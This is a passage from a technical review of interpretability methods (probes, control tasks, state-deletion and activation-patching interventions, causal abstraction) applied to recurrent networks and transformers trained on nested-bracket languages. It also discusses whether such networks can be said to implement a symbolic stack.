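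The test is still valid when the classifiers are retrained, because a classifier can't recover a bracket type that the frozen network's state doesn't contain. Any accuracy above chance at position eight therefore comes from information the network kept. If the network stored only the top five brackets, accuracy would be at chance from position six onwards, so good accuracy at those positions would rule out such a memory.

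But the new classifiers can fit any arrangement that works at depth ten, including one unrelated to the code the network uses at depth five. A stricter test would apply the original five classifiers, unchanged, to states with six to ten open brackets. If they still identify the top five entries correctly, the extra brackets have not disturbed the existing code. Reporting how often the model closes brackets correctly at the new depths would also help, because its output layers were not retrained.

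The network also read the deep brackets in this test fairly recently. In a complete string of at most 40 symbols, ten brackets can be open together no later than the 30th symbol, so the network read the bottom one at most 29 symbols earlier. It might retain traces of its inputs for that long without having learned anything about brackets.

### Controls for what the probe does itself

Suppose a network stores its last 40 symbols in order and never matches any brackets. A linear classifier could still do part of the matching itself by adding 1 for each opening bracket of a given type and subtracting 1 for each closing one, which counts how many brackets of that type are open. With one bracket open, this count identifies its type exactly. With five different types open, it narrows the type at any stack position to five candidates, and picking one at random gives 20% accuracy, compared with 3.3%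 for guessing among all types.

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of the accuracy comes from such traces, and the share can be large. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and compared ELMo with an untrained LSTM that received its word vectors.

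To measure how much a probe could learn by memorising, they also gave it a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
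|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The untrained network scores nearly as high as the trained ones on accuracy. Selectivity distinguishes the trained networks from the untrained one more clearly. It also shows that the more complex probe was 0.1 points more accurate and much better at memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

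Copying this control directly to brackets would not work well. With only 60 symbols, a probe could easily memorise a random label for each one, and selectivity would be near zero or negative for almost any network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly objects to the original method on the grounds that fixed random labels may produce a trivial task best solved by pure memorisation. A more demanding control would assign a random label to every combination of the last two or three symbols.

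An alternative is to measure a probe's effort as well as its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Without the states, sending one of 30 equally likely bracket types takes 4.9 bits. A probe that needs many examples to learn the types saves fewer bits than one that needs few, even if both end up equally accurate.

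Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used a control probe on bracket languages, but only for depth. They probed transformers for the depth of separate stacks and concluded that the models learn stack-like representations. However, each stack holds only one type of bracket, so a model that only counted brackets would give the same result.

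A follow-up, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), trained a control probe on permuted depth labels and reports selectivities from 48.8% with one bracket type to 85.8% with six, but it scored the control probe on the original labels. A probe that perfectly memorised the permuted labels would still score badly on the original ones, so high selectivity on this measure, unlike on Hewitt and Liang's, doesn't rule out memorisation.

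Takashiro and colleagues compare their probes with chance and with other trained networks. They don't report results for an untrained network, a control task or a baseline that uses only recent symbols. For old brackets, the age curves largely replace the recent-symbol baseline, because a record of the last w symbols contains nothing about a bracket older than w. Memorisation, which a control task would test for, is a smaller concern than in natural language because a probe can't identify a random bracket from far back in the string by memorising labels for familiar symbols. The untrained network is the most important omission, especially for the depth test.

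### Distinguishing slots from scales

Stack entries that a probe can read could be stored in a slot code, which uses separate directions for each position, or in a code that stores every position along the same directions at different scales. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) reports both codes in trained GRUs. The networks had to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. GRUs of all sizes repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, but what a probe could recover depended heavily on size.

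| Hidden units | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Scale-aware probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The 1% score is below the 3.3% expected from guessing a single symbol, so these scores evidently count whole sequences. The scale-aware probe identifies the symbol with the largest scale, subtracts its contribution and repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation and note that it suits reading a sequence in order or in reverse; a stack needs reverse order.

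For a stack, such a code could be

h = e_1 + 0.4 e_2 + 0.16 e_3 + …,

where e_j is the vector for the type at position j. To push, the network multiplies h by 0.4 and adds the new bracket's vector. To pop, it subtracts the top vector and divides by 0.4. If the 30 type vectors are perpendicular, the top bracket always contributes more than all the others combined. A linear classifier trained to read position two would still give its highest score to the type on top, and would be right only when the two types happened to match, which is 1/30 of the time. The fast-slow model's readable lower positions are therefore evidence against this simplest scale code.

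The position-one classifier can provide a more direct test. The test multiplies the position-one weights W_1 by the difference between the hidden states of two strings that differ only in the type of the second open bracket. Applying the classifier to the whole state would not distinguish the two codes, because it returns the top bracket under either one. The example below uses three bracket types in the order `(`, `[`, `{`, with the top of the stack at the right.

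| | Slots, top first | Scale code |
|---|---|---|
| State for `[(` | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| State for `{(` | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0.4 |
| Difference | 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1 | 0, −0.4, 0.4 |
| Position-one scores | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.4, 0.4 |

The position-one classifier correctly identifies the new second bracket as `{` in the scale code but gives no signal in the slot code. Repeating this test for every pair of positions would show which positions share directions.

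This test could still give the wrong result if a network uses several scales at once. Suppose one group of units holds A = e_1 + 0.4 e_2 and another holds B = e_1 + 0.8 e_2. A linear classifier can recover the top bracket from 2A − B and the second from (B − A)/0.4, and the position-one classifier ignores the second bracket just as it would with slots. Comparing how the state moves when the bracket at each position changes avoids this problem. In this example, changing `[` to `{` at position one moves the state in almost the same direction as the same change at position two, with a cosine of 0.95. The cosine would be 0 for slots and 1 for a single scale.

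The five accuracy curves can also help show whether slots are counted from the top of the stack or from the bottom. In a bottom-first code, the second bracket from the top is in slot 2 at depth three and slot 3 at depth four. A classifier for position two would have to weight slot 2 above slot 3 at depth three and below it at depth four, which a single set of weights can't do. Position one doesn't have this problem, because weights that double from each slot to the next always favour the top bracket. Nor does position five, which is always slot 1 when at most five brackets are open. A bottom-first code could therefore give perfect accuracy at positions one and five but not at two, three or four, so near-perfect curves for all five positions would rule it out.

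## Interventions that test whether the network uses what can be read

To test whether a network uses a bracket that a probe can read, a researcher has to change the state mid-run and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Deleting a direction

Suppose w is a vector of length 1 along which a probe reads depth. The edit

h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes everything the state holds along w and leaves the rest alone. If accuracy then falls much further than it does for random directions, something later in the network was using that part of the state.

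If deleting a unit that holds the depth doesn't lower accuracy, the network may still use depth. For example, two units might both hold the depth, and the output layer might allow a closing bracket whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Deleting either unit wouldn't change when a closing bracket is allowed, because the other is at least 1 whenever a bracket is open.

A fall in accuracy can also be misleading. Deletion sets the value along w to 0, which is the code for an empty stack if the network stores depth directly. The network then has the wrong depth, which may lower accuracy more than having no depth information would.

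### Copying part of a state

In activation patching, the researcher stores a state from a source run and inserts it into a target run. A recurrent network carries information forward only through its state, so copying the whole state (including an LSTM's cell state) turns the rest of the target run into a continuation of the source run. Only a partial copy is therefore informative.

Copying only part of a state can create a state that the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces states outside the natural range for almost any shape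 except a box aligned with the axes, and they found such drift with three common intervention methods. The drift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that natural states never activate, and the output may still seem to confirm the hypothesis being tested.

Choosing the directions from a probe causes a different problem. In the two-scale code from the previous section, one group of units holds A = e_1 + 0.4 e_2 and another holds B = e_1 + 0.8 e_2, where e_1 and e_2 represent the top two brackets. A probe reads the second bracket from B − A. Changing that bracket moves A by 0.4 and B by 0.8, which is quite different from moving along the probe's direction. If a researcher swaps in a new second bracket along the probe's direction, the probe reads the new bracket correctly, but the edit also reduces the top bracket's lead over the next type from 1 to 0.4.

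### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right directions by training. For a bracket network, the variable might be the type of the second open bracket, and the method would work like this:

1. Run the frozen network on a target string and a source string, and record both states.
2. Rotate both states with a matrix Q, replace the first d coordinates of the target with those of the source, and rotate back.
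3. Continue the target run from the edited state.
4. Compare the network's answers with those a stack program would give if only its second entry had changed.
5. Adjust Q to reduce the errors, then measure accuracy on new pairs of strings.

With D as a diagonal matrix that selects the first d coordinates, the edited state is

ĥ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source].

Because the search selects any edit that produces the right answers, it can find directions that the network never uses for this purpose. Suppose a state has three units. Unit t is +1 for a round bracket and −1 for a square one, unit u has the same value but the network never uses it, and unit c is always 0. The output layer computes t + 3c and outputs `)` if the result is positive and `]` if it is negative. If the target has a square bracket and the source a round one, a swap along the direction halfway between u and c moves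 the target from (−1, −1, 0) to (−1, 0, 1). The output score changes from −1 to 2, so the answer changes to `)`.

The swap works every time, in both directions, although the network stores in t the type it uses. Swapping u alone or c alone would expose the problem, because neither swap would change anything. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this problem an interpretability illusion and reports that it also affects subspaces of more than one dimension.

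### Attention to the matching bracket

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, by Aryan Sharma, Cutter Dawes and Shivam Raval, applies several of these methods to transformers with two layers and one attention head. The main models learned Dyck-(20, 10) from 10,000 strings. Four harder variants had 20 to 40 bracket types, depth limits of 10 to 18 and 200,000 training strings. The models were at least 98% accurate on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their partners.

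They probed for three variables: depth, distance (how far apart two symbols are in the tree of nested brackets) and the top of the stack. A linear probe identified the top of the stack perfectly, even on longer or deeper strings. Depth and distance were harder to read. In the main model, which had 64 dimensions, the probe's predictions correlated with depth at 0.67 on ordinary strings and 0.18 on longer ones. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35 even on ordinary strings. In the harder variants, the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance.

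Deleting the depth directions did not affect accuracy in the harder variants. For distance, Sharma and colleagues deleted subspaces of different sizes from the main model and compared them with random subspaces.

| Dimensions deleted (of 64) | Change in accuracy, distance subspace | Change in accuracy, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
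| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Deleting the small distance subspaces did much less damage than deleting random ones. This is probably because the network spreads bracket type over many dimensions, so deleting a random subspace damages that information, while the directions the distance probe found hold little of it.

The attention test gave the opposite result. The second layer puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket when a closing bracket is due. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection, accuracy in the harder variants fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection. The random control is weak because nearly all other connections carry almost no attention. However, accuracy after blocking the matching connection was about 4.6% with 20 bracket types, 3.3% with 30 and 2.2% to 2.7% with 40. This is close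 to guessing among the types, so the models evidently had no other usable record of the type.

Activation patching located the same step. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model gave a wrong answer, then restored parts of the original run at the answer's position. Restoring the state before the second layer's attention recovered nothing, so the type had not yet reached that position. Restoring the state after that attention recovered everything, but the researchers acknowledge that this was inevitable because the rest of the computation depends only on the restored state.

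#### Why depth may still matter

The accuracy score is a weak test of whether the network uses depth. When the next symbol is a closing bracket, the model has to predict its type, which depth doesn't determine. Depth is needed to tell whether the string can end and whether the depth limit allows another opening bracket, but the score doesn't measure either decision.

The probes read the state that leaves the last layer, so deleting depth there comes after both rounds of attention. The deletion can show that the output layer doesn't need depth, but not that the attention didn't use depth to find the matching bracket.

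A further experiment suggests that it did. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide where to look. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Keeping only the probe directions also disrupted attention, so the routing depends on them but also on something else. They compared these effects with the weak effects of deleting the same directions from the state, but not with the effects of random deletions from the queries and keys, so removing any directions could have caused part of the damage.

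Depth would be useful for this routing because the top of the stack is the latest opening bracket at the current depth. The two-layer construction of Sarrof and colleagues finds it using this fact. The paper's claim that only the top of the stack is "causally used" is therefore too strong. Its experiments support only the conclusion that the output layer can identify the bracket without the depth and distance directions.

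Deleting the direction that encodes the top of the stack also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention, although the output layer must get the bracket type from the final state. The deletion evidently left enough information about the type in that state, since 20 types can occupy up to 19 dimensions. Other deletions that appear harmless could also have left enough information behind.

One additional training run produced a model that relied on attention in a different layer, the first. In a related test on subject-verb agreement, blocking the second layer's connection reduced the accuracy of three of four models to chance. The fourth also used the first layer and failed only when the researchers blocked the connections in both layers.

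### Counter languages, where deletion destroys accuracy

Tiwari and colleagues found that linear probes could read stack depths from transformers trained on Dyck-1 and on shuffle languages, in which each bracket type balances separately. They left open whether the networks use these depths. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, by Nishit Singh, addressed this question with the same kind of one-layer transformer.

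Singh trained a linear classifier to predict the depth for one bracket type. He used its weights to compute the direction it responds to most strongly, then deleted that direction from the transformer's final state. In the shuffle of six bracket types, the share of strings the transformer handled perfectly fell to near zero. Deleting random directions had no effect.

The apparent contradiction with the results for Dyck-(20, 10) comes from a difference between the tasks. In a shuffle language, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Because the output layer is linear, the final state must contain a direction that separates depth zero from all other depths, and a good depth probe will probably find something close to it. Deleting this direction removes the information that determines the answer. In the Dyck experiment, the answer is a bracket type, which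 depth doesn't determine.

Singh's scores also exaggerate the contrast, because he counts a whole string as wrong if any prediction in it is wrong. Accuracy per position fell less sharply.

Singh concludes that the stack representation is causally necessary for the model's internal computation. But he passed the edited state only through the output layer, without rerunning the transformer, so the experiment shows that the output layer uses the depth, not that the transformer uses it at an earlier stage. He proposes intervening in the middle of the network as the next step.

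Running both tests on one network would settle much of this. For example, a transformer could be trained on Dyck-(20, 10) to predict the full set of legal symbols. If the explanation above is right, deleting depth from its final state should disrupt its predictions of when the string may end but leave its predictions of the closing bracket's type mostly intact.

### Deleting a stack code from a language model

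Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, deleted much more of the stack, and at an earlier stage. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text and code. It predicts the correct closing bracket 61.4% of the time when there are four bracket types.

They fitted a code with a contribution for each occupied place on the stack and another for the type of bracket in it. With six places and four types, this code spans 24 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 14.8% when they removed those dimensions from the outputs of eight early components, but was between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed random subspaces of the same size.

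Removing the code from one component at a time usually had much less effect. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for one component and rose by 0.4 for another, but fell by 18.7 for a third. The network evidently relies on the code in several components, so a researcher who removed it from only one could easily underestimate its importance.

The fitted code explained only 8% to 13% of the variance in the model's states in the three layers for which Ji and colleagues report it. PCA could therefore have missed a stack code that the model depends on. Probes, in contrast, can find information that the model doesn't use. A linear probe explained 86% of the variance in depth before the model was trained, probably because averaging over the earlier symbols already gives a rough count.

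### Swaps in recurrent networks

A recurrent network can't look back at an earlier bracket, so it must store any bracket that it later closes correctly. But the directions a researcher has found in the network's state may not be the ones it uses. The two recurrent studies below test this by changing the state, though neither involves a stack with several bracket types.

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences, then edited the GRUs' states. To swap single symbols, they learned a separate linear subspace for each position. For example, if the target sequence is X d Y c and the source is b 4 a 1, swapping positions one and three should make the GRU produce b d a c. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

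For small networks, they tested the "onion" code, which separates positions by scale. They changed the symbol at position j with the edit

h′ = h + s_j ∘ (e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the two symbols and s_j is a learned set of scales, one for each unit. The scales can grow or shrink exponentially with position.

| Hidden units | Linear swap, single symbols | Linear swap, pairs | Onion edit |
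|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Fixing the parameters that let the scale vary exponentially reduced the onion edit's success rate to 21%. This is strong evidence that the smallest networks store order by scale. Yet the edit also works in the largest networks, where linear swaps show separate subspaces for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the large networks' gates close one after another, a pattern that a mixture of different scales can imitate. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the code the edit is based on.

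In the network with 256 units, a linear probe recovered 89% of complete sequences, but swapping single symbols worked only 18% of the time, while swapping pairs worked 97% of the time. A probe can therefore read information that a matching edit can't control. If the network stores each symbol in two pairs, one with each neighbour, changing the symbol requires changing both pairs. A network could store the items on a stack in the same way. A closing bracket identifies the item being removed, so a stored pair would let the network look up the item underneath.

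Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used DAS on a counting task in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. GRUs and LSTMs read between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and had to produce as many responses as there had been items. The task resembles the language of n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. At randomly chosen points, the researchers swapped the part of the hidden state thought to encode the count between runs, then checked whether the network produced the right number of responses for the new count.

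When the items and responses used different symbols, the networks aligned best with a program that keeps a record of the phase and a separate count, which rises before the trigger and falls after it. The networks used the same count in both phases, whereas the oscillating networks of the 1990s kept it in a different region of the state for each phase. Swaps became less reliable for larger counts and for larger differences between the two runs, so the count behaves more like a graded quantity than an exact integer.

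In one LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely. Swapping both produced the right behaviour only 39.9% of the time, and the errors showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. The two units therefore didn't control the count by themselves, although a plot of them would have looked like a counter.

When items and responses used the same symbol, swaps based on a rotation did poorly. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, and the GRUs' accuracy rose above 95%. But it was that high both for the program with one count and for a program that counts items and responses separately. The single count is the difference between the other two, so a flexible linear map can convert one description into the other. With even more flexible maps, a successful swap is even weaker evidence about the network's own method, which also limits claims about a symbolic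 stack.

### A swap test for the fast-slow model

Takashiro and colleagues report probes, PCA plots and energy traces, but no intervention on their model's state. Their probes can read all five open brackets from that state, so a natural test is to edit the state to change the type of one bracket below the top of the stack, then check whether the model later closes the new type.

The test needs a source prefix that differs from the target in the other positions as well as in the buried bracket. If the two prefixes differ only in the buried bracket, as `([{` and `(<{` do, copying the entire state from one run to the other would pass the test automatically. Such pairs are still useful for finding out how the state changes with that bracket.

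Swapping only the second bracket from the top of the source `{<(` into the same position in the target `([{` should make the model continue as if it had read `(<{`.

| Next symbol | Answer without the swap | Answer after a successful swap |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `)` | `)` |
| `)` | `}` | `}` |
| `}` | `]` | `>` |
| `]` without the swap, `>` with it | `)` | `)` |

Only the third answer should change, and it should change to the source's bracket, which a random error would match about once in 30 times. Success would show that the model can hold an altered bracket and also bring it to the top when `{` closes, as a pop does. The edit changes the second position, but the answer depends on the first, so the model itself must have moved the new bracket.

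If the third answer stays `]` after the edit, either the model has another copy of the bracket or it doesn't use the edited directions. If the second answer changes, the edit has also disturbed the top of the stack, which would happen if the model stored both brackets along the same directions. If the third answer is neither `]` nor `>`, the model may store neighbouring brackets in pairs.

#### Which parts of the state to swap

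One could find where the bracket is stored by swapping, one at a time, the first layer's state, the second layer's state, the queue of four readouts, and the second layer's last readout. The first layer receives no feedback from the second, so it has to keep its own record of any old bracket it supplies.

If a researcher edits only the first layer's state, the queue still contains readouts from before the edit. Four new symbols replace all of them, so two balanced pairs between the edit and the closing bracket would clear them out. If the model still gives the old answer after those pairs, the second layer probably has its own record of the bracket.

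Within each layer, swapping single coordinates would break the rule that every vector has length 1. For example, copying the second coordinate of (0, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and rescaling that to length 1 gives a direction that occurred in neither run. Swapping whole vectors keeps every length at 1, though the combination of vectors may still be new to the model. If whole-vector swaps are too coarse, a learned rotation could select finer parts of the state, with rescaling after each edit.

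The model also starts from random vectors and rotates them as it runs, so both runs should have the same starting state and the same number of symbols. Otherwise, the swap could mix vectors at different stages of rotation.

#### Controls and longer strings

Swapping from a source with the same second bracket but different neighbours should leave every answer unchanged. Repeating the swap with the same number of randomly selected vectors would show how much damage swapping causes in general. The researcher should include only pairs that the model answers correctly without an edit, and should choose the vectors on one set of strings before testing them on another.

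The test would be more demanding if vectors chosen at depth three were tested at depths four and five, where the same position is further from the bottom of the stack. Adding thousands of balanced symbols between the swap and the closing bracket would also make it harder. The model's repeated updates might correct small errors in the edit, or the model might drift back to the old bracket. If it holds the new bracket as long as one it actually read, the edit has probably produced a state much like those the model reaches naturally.

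## When a hidden state counts as a symbolic stack

If someone ran the swap test on the fast-slow model and it succeeded, we would know that the model stores a buried bracket and later closes it. That may or may not mean the model has a stack, because researchers use "has a stack" for claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The hidden state varies with depth or bracket type | A trace, plot or regression, with a control for recent symbols |
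| Decoding | A fixed readout recovers the variable on new strings | Probe accuracy on longer and deeper strings, compared with an untrained network |
| Use | The variable affects what the network does next | Edits to the state that change later answers as predicted, with random edits as a control |
| Push and pop | The same two operations add and remove brackets of any type at any depth | Edits that change one stack entry and survive later pushes and pops, including types and depths left out of the analysis |

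A hidden state should be called a symbolic stack only if the network updates it with push and pop operations that are the same for every bracket type and depth. A program that pushes `(` and then `[`, for example, runs the same instruction twice with different arguments. An energy trace that follows depth shows only a correlation, though people often cite such evidence to support the stronger claim that the network pushes and pops.

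### The case for reusable parts

A finite automaton can handle Dyck-(30, 5), so success on this language doesn't imply a stack. But the automaton's table would have to list the next stack for every stack and legal bracket. It would have about 50 million entries, half of them pushes and half pops, and each entry would have to identify one of 25,137,931 stacks. That takes about 1.2 billion bits, while the fast-slow model's 1.41 million weights hold about 45 million bits at 32-bit precision. A model of this size that handled every stack correctly could not contain an arbitrary table, so it would have to apply the same rule to many stacks.

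Generalisation beyond the training strings supports the same conclusion. Wiles and colleagues report that networks sometimes learn a rule that no finite automaton can implement, even when a simple automaton would fit the training data.

A shared rule need not involve separate parts, though. The fractal code applies one formula at every depth, but it packs the whole stack into a single number. A more specific proposal is that networks store structures as "fillers" bound to "roles". For a stack, the filler is a bracket type and the role is a position. Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations write this as

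h = Σ_j f_j ⊗ r_j,

where f_j is the vector for the type at position j, r_j is the vector for the position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a fixed linear operation recovers the filler at any position. The slot code is the special case in which each role has its own units.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tested this description on simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 hidden units. The networks read six symbols from a set of 20 and then repeated them, in order or in reverse. Zhang and McCoy froze each network and fitted a vector for each symbol, a vector for each position, and a linear map from the tensor products of these vectors to the hidden state. When they gave the network's decoder the constructed state instead of the real one, it still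 produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. The constructed states explained about 94% of the variance in the real ones.

Linear probes did worse at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs, although the constructed states worked there too. The scale code described earlier would produce this pattern because its roles are single numbers, such as 1, 0.4 and 0.16. They aren't linearly independent, so no linear operation can separate the positions.

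This is good evidence for reusable parts in recurrent networks, but it doesn't yet show a stack. Reversing a sequence does require last-in, first-out order, but all six pushes come before the first pop. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles themselves and analysed only the state at the end of the input. An ordinary list would fit equally well. What makes a list into a stack is how the roles change when a bracket arrives. With the top in position 1, pushing a bracket with filler f should give

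Σ_j f_j ⊗ r_j → f ⊗ r_1 + Σ_j f_j ⊗ S r_j,

where S turns each role into the next one down. S acts only on the roles, so it moves round and square brackets in the same way. A pop removes the top filler and reverses S.

The constructed states could provide a demanding test for bracket networks. A researcher could fit the fillers and roles while leaving out some combinations, such as `{` in third position, then build the state for a stack that includes `{` there. They could insert this state into the network and feed in closing brackets. If the network closed every bracket in the right order, its updates would have popped parts that the researcher assembled. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy found that their fit extended to combinations they had left out.

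### How much depends on the observer

In the early 1990s, researchers often interpreted a recurrent network by dividing its hidden states into regions, treating each region as one state, and writing down the resulting automaton. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that this method can produce automata that the network doesn't implement. Two states of an automaton are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input, and hidden states that are close together may not meet this condition.

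Kolen took a network with three recurrent units and started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh update, the points lay on both sides of the boundary that decides the output. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region the network visits. However finely an observer divides such a space, some region will contain points that eventually lead to different outcomes. A machine extracted from these regions then looks random, although the network is deterministic.

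His second example is a dot that moves around a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. If the dot moves 36° between readings, the record is five r's, five l's, and so on. Dots at other speeds give longer or shorter runs, but the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The records from many such dots form a context-free language, much like n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same dots give three runs of nearly equal length, and a single stack can't check that all three match. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, get the same effect from one system whose speed slowly varies. They conclude that this kind of complexity is not an objective property of the system.

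The argument is weaker for bracket networks than for dots because a bracket network takes input and a dot does not, and the experimenter fixes the input symbols and the correct answers before looking inside. Kolen's own criterion then gives a definite count of states. By the same reasoning that gave Hewitt and colleagues their lower bound, a perfect network for Dyck-(30, 5) needs a distinct state for each of the 25,137,931 stacks, regardless of which regions are chosen. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* proves that any recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its states to mimic the smallest automaton that can do the job. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark.

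Even a perfect match between network states and stacks would not show that the network pushes and pops, because its states could be assigned to the 25 million stacks in any order. Philosophers of computation have discussed a more extreme version of this problem. If implementing a program required only some mapping from physical states to program states, almost anything would implement almost any program. John Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar.

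Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from David Chalmers's reply. Chalmers requires the physical system to have parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, with matching causal relations between them. For a stack, those parts are the entries. Geiger and colleagues make the matching precise with the condition

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

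Here L is the network, H is the stack program, i is an edit to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding edit to the program, and τ translates network states into program states. Running the edited network and then translating its state must give the same result as running the edited program.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement alone doesn't determine where each variable is in the network. To locate the stack entries, a researcher also has to assign each one its own block of coordinates, so that replacing a block changes only that entry. An arbitrary numbering of the stacks would fail this test if the researcher can't choose the coordinates freely.

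### Different networks for the same strings

Networks that solve the same bracket task perfectly can have very different internal parts. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that the second layer can predict correctly at every length only if a matched pair of brackets has no net effect on later predictions. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a prefix. If each pair had a small net effect, enough of them would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open.

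Many attention patterns meet this balance condition. One is uniform attention, which gives every earlier symbol the same weight. To see how that could work, suppose an opening bracket of a given type and depth adds a vector v and its partner adds −v. For `([]{`, the sum is

v(round, 1) + v(square, 2) − v(square, 2) + v(curly, 2) = v(round, 1) + v(curly, 2).

The attention pattern contains no trace of a stack, but its output has one vector for each open bracket, much like a slot code, so an analyst who looked only at the pattern would miss the stack.

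Trained networks also vary in this way. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(2, 4) from 40 random starting points. On one test prefix, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Every model they tested was at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. The transformers in the previous section that attended to the matching bracket had therefore found one of several solutions. Wen and colleagues also prove that, whichever single weight matrix one inspects, it can be identical in two transformers that behave differently.

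They say that none of this contradicts attempts to reconstruct a whole circuit. The balance condition describes a property of all the solutions, and it is useful in practice. Models that violated it more did worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, and an extra training objective that reduced the violations improved their accuracy. A recurrent network has to satisfy a similar condition, because reading `()` must leave all its future answers unchanged.

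The training data may not determine which rule a network learns. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses a task from Li and colleagues (2025) in which transformers classify strings of one bracket type as correctly nested or not. The training set omits strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network can therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

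Wang and Murfet trained 100 transformers on the original data, and most compared totals. On average, the transformers classified 31% of the omitted strings correctly. The researchers then added strings that both rules classify the same way. When these were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%. When the added strings had almost equal totals, it rose to 49.7%.

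Neither rule needs a stack, since there is only one bracket type. But the experiment shows that an analysis of one trained network may not hold for another, even if both are perfect on the training data. Tests outside the training range can help, and here they distinguished the two rules without anyone looking inside a network. However, such tests can only distinguish rules the experimenter has thought of.

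### When the map does the work

Interventions avoid some of these problems, but they depend on how the researcher translates between network states and program states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network that solves a task with any algorithm for it. They assume that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
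- each layer's state preserves the whole input;
- each layer has states that lead to every possible output;
- the algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

If the hidden state preserves the whole input, a flexible map can itself carry out the algorithm by identifying the input, calculating the algorithm's variables, and converting the edited variables into a state that produces the right answer.

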